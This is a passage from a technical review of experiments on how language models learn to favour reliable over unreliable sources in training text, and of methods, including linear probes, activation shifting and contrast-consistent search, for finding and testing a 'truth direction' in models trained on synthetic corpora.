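Krasheninnikov and colleagues started from Pythia, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model pretrained on web text. They ran the experiment 20 times, each time with new tags, new aliases and a new split of the 4,000 people. After the second stage, the model answered questions about aliases with the reliable tag more accurately than those with the other tag. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, overall accuracy was lower but the gap between the tags was wider.

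The difference must come from the first stage. The model had not simply memorised one kind of definition better, since the training loss was practically the same for both. The second stage did not reward treating them differently, because it contained no questions that a definition could help to answer.

An ideal learner would learn far more from a definition tagged as reliable than from one tagged as unreliable. If all 4,000 people are equally likely, a reliable definition identifies one of them, which provides about 12 bits of information. An unreliable definition only rules one person out, which provides less than a thousandth of a bit. The model fell short of this ideal even in the first stage. Its answers about aliases with unreliable definitions were slightly worse than its answers about aliases with no definition, so it was still learning some of the false ones.

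### What the effect depends on

The researchers also tested imperfect tags. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them the same. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of aliases and the unreliable one for 5%, the model absorbed false definitions under the reliable tag more than true definitions under the unreliable one. This happened even though the training data contained five answered questions about each of these aliases, which gave the model direct evidence against the false definitions.

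Word order also mattered. When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the effect appeared only if the person's name came last in the definition. With the ordinary questions, the order alias, person, tag also gave a weaker effect, and the order person, alias, tag gave an apparent effect that the researchers suspect has a different cause. A model that reads "Cleopatra xyz" learns to predict the alias from the name, but the questions require the reverse. Berglund and others call the failure to make this reverse step the reversal curse. Researchers who put the words in the wrong order could have wrongly concluded that models ignore source labels.

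Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at a billion parameters. The experiment requires the model to know, for example, that Socrates did not live in the UK, so smaller models may fail because they lack such knowledge, not because they cannot learn about sources. The researchers also found the effect in GPT-Neo and LLaMA2-7B. They list T5-3B, which has a different architecture, as another replication, but in two-stage training it showed the effect on the dataset about famous people and apparently not on the one about films and books.

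When each alias stands for a number instead of a person, the task requires no outside knowledge. The researchers trained a network with 19 million parameters (not counting its token vectors) from scratch on 8,000 aliases, with 12 questions each in the first stage. Over 50 runs, the effect was weak but statistically very clear. With more questions per alias, the model could reach 99% accuracy on new questions, and the definitions no longer made a difference.

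This suggests that source labels matter most when other evidence is hard to use. Each alias has six questions answered "yes", and each one narrows the number to the eight on its list. If the lists are random, three such questions nearly always leave a single candidate, so an ideal reader would not have needed the first-stage definitions. The small model benefited from them because it was worse at combining questions.

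### The unseen tag

In the second stage, the researchers also defined some aliases under a third tag that the model had never encountered. When asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on these than on aliases with the reliable tag. The researchers say they cannot explain this. When they trained on the data from both stages together, the model did better on aliases with the reliable tag.

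There is therefore good evidence that the model absorbs more from a source with a good record than from one with a bad record. Whether it also absorbs more from a good source than from an unknown one depends on the training procedure. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to discount text tagged unreliable, although that would not explain why it absorbed more from text tagged unknown than from text tagged reliable.

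### Possible mechanisms

Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss two mechanisms, the first of which concerns gradients. The gradient for a document determines how a training step on that document changes the model's parameters. If the gradients for a definition and for the questions about it point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answers. After the first stage, before the model had read any of the new definitions, the researchers found that these directions were more similar for definitions under the reliable tag. When they measured the squared distance between the gradients instead, they found no difference or the reverse, which they attribute to the larger gradients of reliable definitions.

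Earlier theoretical work suggests that training on small batches of documents favours such alignment. In line with this, the effect weakened as batches grew and practically disappeared when each step used all the data. However, models trained on large batches also did worse on everything else, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

The second proposal is that the model stores the two kinds of definition in different places and learns to retrieve only one kind. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations while it read a question about an alias, to predict which tag had marked that alias's definition. The probe did no better than guessing when definitions used the standard word order (tag, alias, person), but it succeeded when the alias came first and the tag second. The reversal curse probably explains the difference, since the model learns to predict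 the tag from the alias only when the alias comes first.

The failed probe makes it unlikely that the model recalls a definition and its tag when answering, then consults its opinion of the source to decide whether to use the definition. The tag seems to take effect earlier, when the model learns the definition. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes a related account, in which the model infers a source's reliability as the hypothesis that best explains the other training data. This account describes that inference well but leaves open how the inferred reliability changes the effect of later training steps.

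A simpler reading is that the tags come to mean something like "is" and "is not". The researchers tried those words as tags and trained only on the second stage. This reproduced only part of the effect, because the model absorbed the "is" statements better when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as a person's country.

### Sources that are right most of the time

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) varied the reliability of two invented news sources. Their training text described 60 fictitious chatbots, and for each one TechNews reported one task and BusinessNews another. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one of the two reports. TechNews's reliability, *p*, was the share of these descriptions that agreed with it, and BusinessNews's was 1 − *p*. After training the 175-billion-parameter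 GPT-3 on this text, the researchers asked it for the tasks of the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the two conflicting reports.

| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that match TechNews (mean of five runs) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% | 2 points |
| 90% | 10% | 100% | 0 points |
| 75% | 25% | 92% | 6 points |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 7 points |

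The model learned which source to follow even when that source was wrong a quarter of the time. The 92% score does not necessarily mean the model did more than match frequencies, which would give TechNews's version a probability of 75%. If the researchers scored the model's likeliest answer, a perfect frequency matcher would have scored 100%, so the score shows which source the model favoured but not how strongly. In the last row, 60% is a little more than one would expect by chance from 100 answers. A model trained on web text might already lean towards a source called TechNews on chatbots.

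The test was also easy in that the model only had to recall a description. In other experiments in the same paper, models had to act on what they had read, for example by answering in German because a document said a chatbot does so. When Berglund and colleagues combined that task with unreliable sources, the early results were inconclusive.

### Useful facts among junk

A mark can also affect how many facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and calculated how many bits of fact each model stored per parameter. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact was repeated 1,000 times and about 1 bit when each was repeated 100 times.

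The researchers then diluted the useful biographies with junk biographies, which had the same format but described 100 million other people. The junk made up seven-eighths of the training text, and each junk biography appeared less than once on average. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, so training was eight times as long, but the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. Longer training restored capacity slowly. With 300 repetitions of the useful facts, capacity was still a third of its level with 100 repetitions and no junk, and even 1,000 repetitions did not fully close the gap.

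When the junk instead repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, it did no harm. A model can quickly memorise so few biographies, and after that they presumably change its parameters little. The damage came from facts that the model could never learn and could not distinguish from the facts worth learning.

Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography removed most of the damage from junk. Capacity was then half of what it had been without junk, and after 300 repetitions it matched the junk-free result for 100. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org. Nobody told the models that the token marked useful text. They note that marking the junk instead would also have worked, but junk on the web comes from too many sites to share one token.

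None of the junk was false, and no biography contradicted another. The useful facts differed from the junk only in how often they recurred. The result shows that models can use a mark to find text worth memorising, but on the web that text would include popular myths as well as popular facts.

Later researchers tested the suggestion about domain names on real text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text and dropped the addresses towards the end of training. Models reached the same performance with up to a third less training, though the researchers could not explain the mechanism. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinarily trained model did after 100 billion. Labels for a document's educational quality or topic made no noticeable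 difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores and topic labels can also help, provided they are fine-grained. These results fit poorly with the idea that models learn faster mainly by learning which sources to trust, because a coarse quality label should then have been enough.

Labels can also hurt a model's performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars, which let the researchers control the hidden properties of every text. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring those properties from short prompts. Similarly, a model that always reads a speaker's name may get less practice at judging the speaker from what he says, a skill needed for Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus.

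### Style, spelling and agreement with the majority

Li and colleagues tested which cues lead a model to favor one of two conflicting biographies of the same invented person. They further trained LLaMA2-7B on five biographies in one style and five in another, with a different set of facts for each style. They measured how often the model gave the first style's version of a fact a higher probability than the second's, so 50% means no preference.

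| Styles compared (first over second) | Average of five attributes | Birth date | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3% |
| Correct spelling over poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |
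| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| Social media over novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 45.8% |

The model preferred formal styles to informal ones and correct spelling to poor spelling, but mostly by modest margins. Much of the average preference comes from birth dates. Without them, the preference for newspapers over novels falls to about 60%, and the preference for correct spelling to about 56%. The preference for newspapers held when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so it does not depend on the training and test styles matching. It also grew with model size in the Pythia family, and two Chinese models showed it for Chinese text.

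Word order could explain some of these preferences. Models often fail to learn from text that puts the birth date before the person's name, as the examples that Li and colleagues give of the novel and newspaper styles both do. Each style has 50 templates, so one example doesn't show how often a style uses this order. If novels used it more often than newspapers, the model would learn fewer facts from them even if it treated the two styles as equally reliable.

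The second half of their study makes that an unlikely explanation for the whole effect. Li and colleagues propose that models favour features that accompany agreement with the rest of the training text. To test this, they varied how many neutral biographies backed each invented newspaper. When the neutral texts supported both newspapers equally, the model showed no preference about people whom no neutral text mentioned. As support shifted towards one newspaper, so did the model's preference. The same happened when the sources differed only in volume number. The preference took time to form and levelled off after about ten passes over the data.

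The researchers then applied the same treatment to real styles. The model's preference for newspapers disappeared when neutral texts supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when the texts supported novels nine to one. If a difference between templates had caused the preference, it would have remained in all three conditions. The experiment does not show that the original preference arose in the same way during training on web text, which the researchers acknowledge they lacked the resources to test directly.

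Later work on larger bodies of artificial text found weaker effects of credibility. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents that all supported the same false claim, then rewrote the documents to mention famous institutions, invented ones or none. This made little difference to how firmly the models believed the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat, mainly in a test that confronted the model with highly technical text. The results do not contradict the earlier experiments, because the training text in those experiments showed which source to favour and gave a competing version of each fact. Here, only the model's earlier knowledge conflicted with the documents.

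### Where two versions sit inside a model

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for where in a network conflicting versions of a fact meet. They further trained four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on 2,000 invented biographies. For half of the people, a second biography gave a different university or employer. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on the same text without the second biographies.

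The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next word. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the two copies grew more certain together until about layer 40. After that, the copy without conflicts became almost completely certain, while the other's uncertainty rose towards 1. If the researchers measured uncertainty in bits, 1 is the uncertainty of two equally likely answers, which frequency matching predicts when each version appears equally often. In the other three models, the copies also diverged only in the last few layers.

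Next, they tried to change the outcome by copying activations from the conflict-free model into the conflicted one. Replacing the output of the most effective single attention layer switched the answer to the other version in 21% to 67% of cases on the invented biographies, depending on the model, and in 14% to 43% on texts about real facts and conflicting counterfactual versions. Amplifying the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the desired answer worked better, succeeding in 84% to 99% of cases on the invented biographies and 48% to 78% on the real facts.

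Pham and colleagues found no single mechanism that settles all conflicts. When they replaced only the heads that mattered in at least half of the cases, they switched at most about half of the answers. They suggest that separate parts of the network retrieve each version and that the stronger signal determines the answer, but they concede their search was coarse. Similarly, there is evidence that Joshi and colleagues' small transformer keeps both answers to an equation up to its last layer.

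The biographies carry no source labels, so the experiment shows how a model handles two versions when neither is marked as more reliable. Repeating it with tagged sources would help explain implicit meta-learning. If the tag affects the model while it is learning a definition, the version from the reliable source should already produce the stronger signal when the last layers retrieve it.

### Predicting other text and telling the truth

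In all the tagged-source experiments, a source counts as reliable because its statements predict something else in the corpus. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tag predicts the answers to questions, TechNews predicts the unsourced descriptions, and the favoured newspapers of Li and colleagues predict the neutral biographies. The researchers describe these other texts as accurate, but the models have no evidence of that. Berglund and colleagues' chatbots are fictional, so the unsourced descriptions are the only standard of accuracy for statements about them.

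Suppose that most people in the town world believe the liars' version of where everyone lives, and that 75% of unsigned documents repeat it. One newspaper, the *Herald*, prints this version, and another, the *Gazette*, prints the truth. Unsigned text agrees with the *Herald* three times as often as with the *Gazette*. If the GPT-3 result carries over, a model trained on this corpus would usually follow the *Herald* about people whom only the two newspapers mention. It would get most of those people's towns wrong, even though it had correctly learned which newspaper better predicts other text.

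Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the same concern about real training data. They suggest that implicit meta-learning could be one way models come to believe true facts, but also that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could make bad sources look reliable. The outcome depends on how accurate the surrounding text is.

A generator could at least separate agreement with many documents from agreement with a coherent world. Unsigned text would support the two newspapers equally often, but the *Gazette*'s claims would fit the map of which river flows past which town, and the *Herald*'s would contradict it. A model that then absorbed more from the *Gazette* would be responding to coherence rather than the amount of support. This would still not be a preference for truth, since globally consistent lies are just as coherent.

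## Checking a learned truth direction against the known generator

A probe that separates true statements from false ones in a small model may be detecting agreement, coherence or another property that correlates with truth. With a known generator, researchers can calculate truth and these other properties for every statement, then write test statements that have some of them but not others. They can then check whether the direction works for new speakers and topics, whether it depends on what the model learned, and whether the model uses it.

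### What else the probe could be detecting

Suppose the town world has two truthful speakers and four liars, all named, and the lies are systematic. Truthful speakers are still right 90% of the time and liars 10%. The correct answer to any question then makes up about 37% of the statements about it, and the lie makes up 63%. A researcher might choose this design to prevent a probe from succeeding by picking the most common answer. But because the lie is more common for all 50 people, a probe trained with the labels "true" and "false" can avoid every mistake by learning that the less common answer is true.

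The table lists what a probe could detect. Its example is a claim by speaker 3, a liar, that Ada lives in town 5. The last column gives the share of ordinary statements that a probe would classify correctly if it detected only the item in that row.

| Property | Value for speaker 3's claim | Ordinary statements classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | False | 100% |
| Commonest answer | Yes (63% of statements about Ada's town) | 100%, by calling the commonest answer false |
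| Speaker group | Lying | 90% |
| Speaker identity | Speaker 3 | 90%, for speakers in the probe's training set |
| Ideal learner's probability that the speaker is truthful | 0 if the speaker is named, 5% if not | 90% with names, 100% for single unsigned statements |
| Answer length | One token, like the correct answer | 63%, by calling everything false |

The ideal learner's probability that a speaker is truthful depends on whether the documents are signed. If they are unsigned, it starts at one in three. If the learner knows where everyone lives, a true statement raises it to 82% and a false one lowers it to 5%. After a single unsigned statement, the learner's estimate of the speaker's honesty therefore can't be distinguished from the truth of the statement.

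### Test statements on which the properties disagree

To separate truth from frequency, the researcher can reverse the proportions for half of the people. If each truthful speaker talks about these people four times as often as each liar does, 63% of the statements about them give the correct answer and 37% give the lie. Suppose Ben is one of them, and he lives in town 7 but the liars say he lives in town 8. The test set then contains eight kinds of statement in equal numbers.

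| Statement | True | Commonest answer | Truthful speaker | This speaker's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker 1: Ada lives in town 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Speaker 1: Ada lives in town 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speaker 3: Ada lives in town 4 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Speaker 3: Ada lives in town 5 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Speaker 1: Ben lives in town 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speaker 1: Ben lives in town 8 | No | No | Yes | No |
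| Speaker 3: Ben lives in town 7 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Speaker 3: Ben lives in town 8 | No | No | No | Yes |

Any two columns agree on exactly half of the rows, so a probe that detects only one of the other properties scores 50%. Its errors show which property it detects. If it learned from people like Ada that rare answers are true, it will be right about Ada every time and wrong about Ben every time. If it detects the speaker's group, it will accept everything speaker 1 claims and reject everything speaker 3 claims. If a probe responds to several properties at once, the researcher can measure each property's contribution by comparing the probe's average output on that property's "yes" and "no" rows, because the columns are uncorrelated.

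For unsigned documents, the researcher needs longer sequences. After two true statements and a false one, the learner's probability that the speaker is truthful is 82%, the same as after one true statement. A probe that detects the speaker's honesty would label the false statement true. After two false statements and a true one, the probability is 5%, and the probe would label the true statement false. Unsigned documents are also a better place to look for a truth direction, because a model given the speaker's name does not need one to predict the next answer.

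A probe can fail this test even if the model has a truth direction, because the probe may have learned to use frequency or names from the ordinary statements. To check, the researcher can train a second probe on all eight kinds of statement and test it on people who were not in its training data.

### New speakers, arbitrary labels and retrained models

There are only 100 distinct claims about who lives where, two for each person. With 256 activations per token, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on that many points. The probe must therefore be tested on people who are not in its training set. Training it on claims about towns and testing it on claims about rivers also shows whether the direction is specific to one kind of fact.

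Testing a probe on speakers left out of its training, which Joshi and colleagues did not do, exposes a different fault. If the model merely stores six unrelated names, a probe trained on speakers 1, 3 and 4 will not work for speakers 2, 5 and 6.

A control probe measures how much of a probe's score comes from its own capacity to memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that label each word in a sentence as one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. On the activations of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with an extra layer scored about the same on the real labels (97.3%) but 92.8% on the random ones, because it could memorise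 more of them.

Later researchers criticised this test. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no trained parameters would do well on the random labels by returning the label each word had in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends on the model's activations as well as the probe.

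In the town world, random groups of speakers make a better control than random labels for claims, because every probe trained on random labels would score about 50% on new people. Six speakers form 15 possible pairs, only one of which is the truthful pair. For each pair, the researcher trains a probe to detect whether one of its two members is speaking, and tests it on new people. If the other 14 probes work as well as the one for the truthful pair, the activations identify individual speakers, and the success of the truthful pair's probe is no evidence that the model treats those two speakers as a group.

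The researcher can also change the corpus and train the model again. Suppose every speaker tells the truth 37% of the time, independently for each statement about people like Ada. Each answer is as common as before, but speakers no longer differ in how often they tell the truth, and one statement no longer helps predict whether the next is true. A direction that still separates true from false statements probably reflects frequency or a design fault, such as longer wrong answers. The researcher has to calculate what should disappear, since intuition can mislead. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues' simplified model formed a truth direction even though it was trained only on true documents.

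### Comparing the model with the ideal learner

The generator also fixes the lowest loss that any model can reach. For people like Ada, a model that ignores who is speaking has an average loss of at least 0.95 bits on the answer, while one that uses the speaker's name can reach 0.47. If the trained model's loss is close to 0.95, the model has not learned to use the speakers' reliability, and a successful probe must have found something else.

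A stricter comparison checks whether the model's activations contain the ideal learner's estimates. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison using hidden Markov processes. Such a process is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and may move to another state, and the reader sees only the symbols. The town world is a special case in which the hidden state is the unnamed speaker, who stays the same throughout the document.

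Their main process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. In the version used for their network, the process stays in its state 90% of the time, and each state emits its own symbol 85% of the time. The ideal learner's *belief state* consists of the probabilities of the three hidden states. Writing it as a row vector $\eta$, the learner updates it after each symbol $x$ by Bayes' rule,

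$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where the matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. A learner who begins with equal probabilities and reads "A" gives the first state 85%. If the next symbol is also "A", this rises to 97%. If it is "B", the learner gives the second state 59% and the first 36%.

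Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle. For Mess3, the points that the learner can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol and then fitted a linear map from its 64 final-layer activations to the ideal learner's belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it was still clear when they fitted the map on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

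This result cannot show that the network represents the hidden state itself. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that in Mess3 the belief state and the probabilities of the next symbol are linear functions of each other, so no linear probe can tell them apart. The same problem arises in a corpus where the lie is always the most common answer.

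Shai and colleagues distinguished belief states from next-bit predictions with a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 0 if the first two are equal and 1 if they differ. Some of its 36 belief states predict the same next bit but different later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept information that it would need only later, although training rewarded it only for predicting the next symbol.

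However, no single layer contained the representation, and the researchers recovered it only by combining the activations of all layers. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. A linear probe that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

High probe scores can also be weak evidence of what a model has learned. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and six symbols. The symbols revealed the hidden state clearly in one version, moderately in another and poorly in a third. Linear probes recovered the ideal learner's beliefs well in all three (R² of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78). But probes on an untrained network with the same architecture did about as well, and so did a probe that used only the last four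 symbols. The ideal learner's beliefs about such processes probably depend mostly on recent symbols, which even an untrained network passes along in scrambled form.

X stopped training once each model's loss was within 0.02 nats of the optimum (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In the third version, a model could meet this target without learning anything about the context. The probabilities that X lists imply that even a reader who knew the hidden state exactly would gain only about 0.019 nats over one who ignored the earlier symbols. The gap to the optimum is therefore informative only when compared with how much knowing the feature reduces the loss, which is 0.48 bits per answer in the town world.

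### Shifting the activations

A probe may recover the ideal learner's estimates using information that has no influence on the model's output. To test for this, a researcher shifts the activations along the probe's direction and compares the new output with the generator's prediction.

In the town world, an unsigned document might begin with the true claim that Ada lives in town 4 and then turn to Carl, for whom the lie is also the more common answer. The ideal learner gives Carl's true town a probability of 75%, but would give it 14% if the claim about Ada had been false. Moving the activations from the "true" side to the "false" side should therefore lower the probability of Carl's true town to about 14%, raise that of the liars' town from 25% to about 86%, and leave the other eight towns near zero. If the probability spreads over all ten towns instead, the shift has only disrupted the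 model. This test cannot distinguish a direction for the truth of Ada's statement from one for the speaker's honesty, because the statement affects the prediction only as evidence about the speaker. Only the sequences in which a statement contradicts the speaker's record can distinguish the two directions.

Shai and colleagues did not shift any activations, but Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did so in the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They first fitted an ordinary linear regression, which recovered the belief states almost perfectly. However, shifting the activations along its directions had practically no effect on the network's output. They then fitted a *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty for large weights. Its error in recovering the belief states was about 40 times as large, but shifting the activations along its directions changed the output roughly as expected from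 the generator. The error in the shifted output was about a hundredth of that with the ordinary regression.

To explain the difference, Emneby and colleagues rotate the activations so that the directions are uncorrelated. The weight that a probe gives to each direction is then

$$w = \frac{c}{v + \lambda/n},$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the target, $v$ is their variance, $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty and $n$ is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, and another has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, they get weights of 0.5 and 10, so the probe relies mostly on a direction that barely varies. If $\lambda/n$ is 0.01, the weights are about 0.5 and 0.1. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ carried 92% of the ordinary probe's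 squared weight. Variation that small may be no more than rounding error.

Held-out data did not reveal the problem, because the ordinary probe also recovered the beliefs more accurately than the ridge probe on sequences that neither had been fitted to. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the size of the penalty by its effect on the model's output. When the generator is known, researchers know what that effect should be. The paper's theory covers regression on continuous quantities, though, and most truth probes are classifiers.

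Marks and Tegmark also found that classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in how much their directions influence a model. They compared logistic regression, the usual way of training a probe, with a simpler method that takes the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. Both classified Spanish translations about equally well. But the simpler method's direction moved LLaMA-2-13B 85% and 97% of the way between "false" and "true", while the logistic regression direction from the same training statements moved it only 33% and 52%.

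The strongest result of this kind comes from *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), in which Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained transformers on sequences produced by two simulated agents responding to each other. Linear probes found the beliefs about each agent in a separate part of the activations. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, which closed about 98% of the gap between the model's output and the exact prediction for the new combination of beliefs. This replacement did not work for every process they tried. A similar test in the town world would show whether a model keeps a separate reliability estimate for each speaker in a conversation.

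### True statements and likely ones

The last column of the test set gives the speaker's usual answer, which plays the role that likely text plays in natural language. To study likely text, Marks and Tegmark used text with no truth value that ended in either the most likely word or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on that text classified truth poorly wherever likely statements tended to be false.

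However, the direction their simpler method found on this text moved LLaMA-2-13B 70% of the way from "false" to "true" on Spanish translations, and 54% of the way from "true" to "false". Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain why it worked so well, but they note that truth and likelihood are almost interchangeable for these translations. A shift that works only on such statements is therefore weak evidence for a truth direction. Shifting activations on true but unlikely statements would be a fairer test, and a generator can produce as many of these as needed.

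Negation is a natural source of such statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent how closely two things are associated, as Beijing is with China. This feature would correlate positively with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" and negatively in statements like "Beijing is not in China". In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned only in layers after those. Probes trained on both kinds of statement generalised better, mostly because they did better on other negated statements.

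In the town world, the generator can remove the association by making half of the statements negations. Truthful speakers would usually say, for example, that Ben doesn't live in town 8, and liars would usually say that he doesn't live in town 7. Both towns then appear beside Ben's name equally often, so how often a town appears with his name gives no clue to where he lives. The researcher trains the probe on affirmative statements about some people and tests it on negated statements about others. This test is fair only if the model has learned what "not" means, which the researcher can check from its predictions.

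### What the generator cannot verify

As in the arithmetic corpus, the answer key can change while the text and the model stay the same. A second researcher whose key counts the four liars' version as true will find the same direction with its sign reversed, and his probe will pass every check that the first researcher's probe passed. The checks can show that a direction follows one group's version of the facts, but only the key labels that version as true.

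Including a topic on which the two truthful speakers share a mistake can help show whether a direction tracks the truth or only their version of it. A direction that follows their version will be wrong on that topic. This test is informative only if the corpus also contains some trace of the correct answer, such as the postman's delivery records, because otherwise no model could learn that answer.

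Tests inside the corpus cannot show that the direction would mean the same thing in other text. Statements can separate truth from rival properties in the corpus because the researcher controls how often each speaker makes each claim. In web text, truth could be accompanied by properties the generator never included, such as an author's education or a publisher's habit of correcting errors. The ideal learner also becomes harder to calculate as the generator grows. Shai and colleagues expect that for natural language the belief states would have more dimensions than a model's activations, so a model could store them only in compressed form. They leave open which information the model would keep, so researchers would no longer have an exact standard for checking a probe.

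## Finding the truth without labels in such models

Label-free methods are meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Researchers can simulate this situation using training data from a known generator. They give the method a trained model and a list of questions, and use the true answers only to score the method's answers.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that either a statement or its negation is true, but not both.

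1. The researcher turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Does Ada live in town 4? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Does Ada live in town 4? No" ($x^-$), and records the model's activations at the end of each.
2. The researcher subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". Otherwise the last word would be the most obvious difference between the two texts.
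3. A linear probe turns each adjusted activation into a probability $p$ that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all pairs of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

4. The probe's answer is "yes" if the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ is above 0.5.

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would meet this condition, so the confidence term, on the right, penalises probabilities near 0.5.

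Neither term refers to truth. Suppose truthful speakers in the town world say Ada lives in town 4 and liars say she lives in town 5. The table gives the loss of several probes on the question of whether she lives in town 4.

| What the probe follows | p("Yes") | p("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| What a liar would say | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
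| The truth, less confidently | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Nothing (undecided) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nothing (accepts both answers) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.9025 | 1.7125 |

The liar's answers score exactly as well as the truth, or better if the activations separate the liar's "yes" and "no" more sharply.

The loss also does not determine which end of the direction means "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. This takes one bit from the answer key, but in a fully symmetric town world that bit is all a learner lacks. If the questions covered only the two towns that speakers name for each person, a probe that perfectly separated the two groups' versions would score 100% under this rule, whereas without the key it would have a 50% chance of choosing the correct reading.

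Burns and colleagues suggest using conjunctions to find which end of a direction means "false" without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement, so the conjunction should lie towards the "false" end. This would probably fail with systematic liars. If a sentence joins the truthful group's town for Ada to the liars' town for Ben, neither group would assert it, so its position wouldn't show which group's version is true.

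On ten sets of ordinary questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (corrected for bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar prompt, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop. They did not test CCS on models that lie, because they knew of no suitable set-up.

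### Planted features

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem in the table is general. For any rule that sorts questions into two groups, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it gives "Yes" probability 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and gives "No" the opposite. The theorem shows that such a probe exists, but not that it can be linear or that training would find it. The researchers therefore planted features in prompts to see which ones the methods would find.

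The experiments mainly used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In one, half of the prompts, chosen at random, ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, chance level. Two other label-free methods, which look for the direction of greatest variation or for clusters, sorted the reviews by the planted word instead. CCS gave different results from different random starting points, and many of its probes identified the word perfectly.

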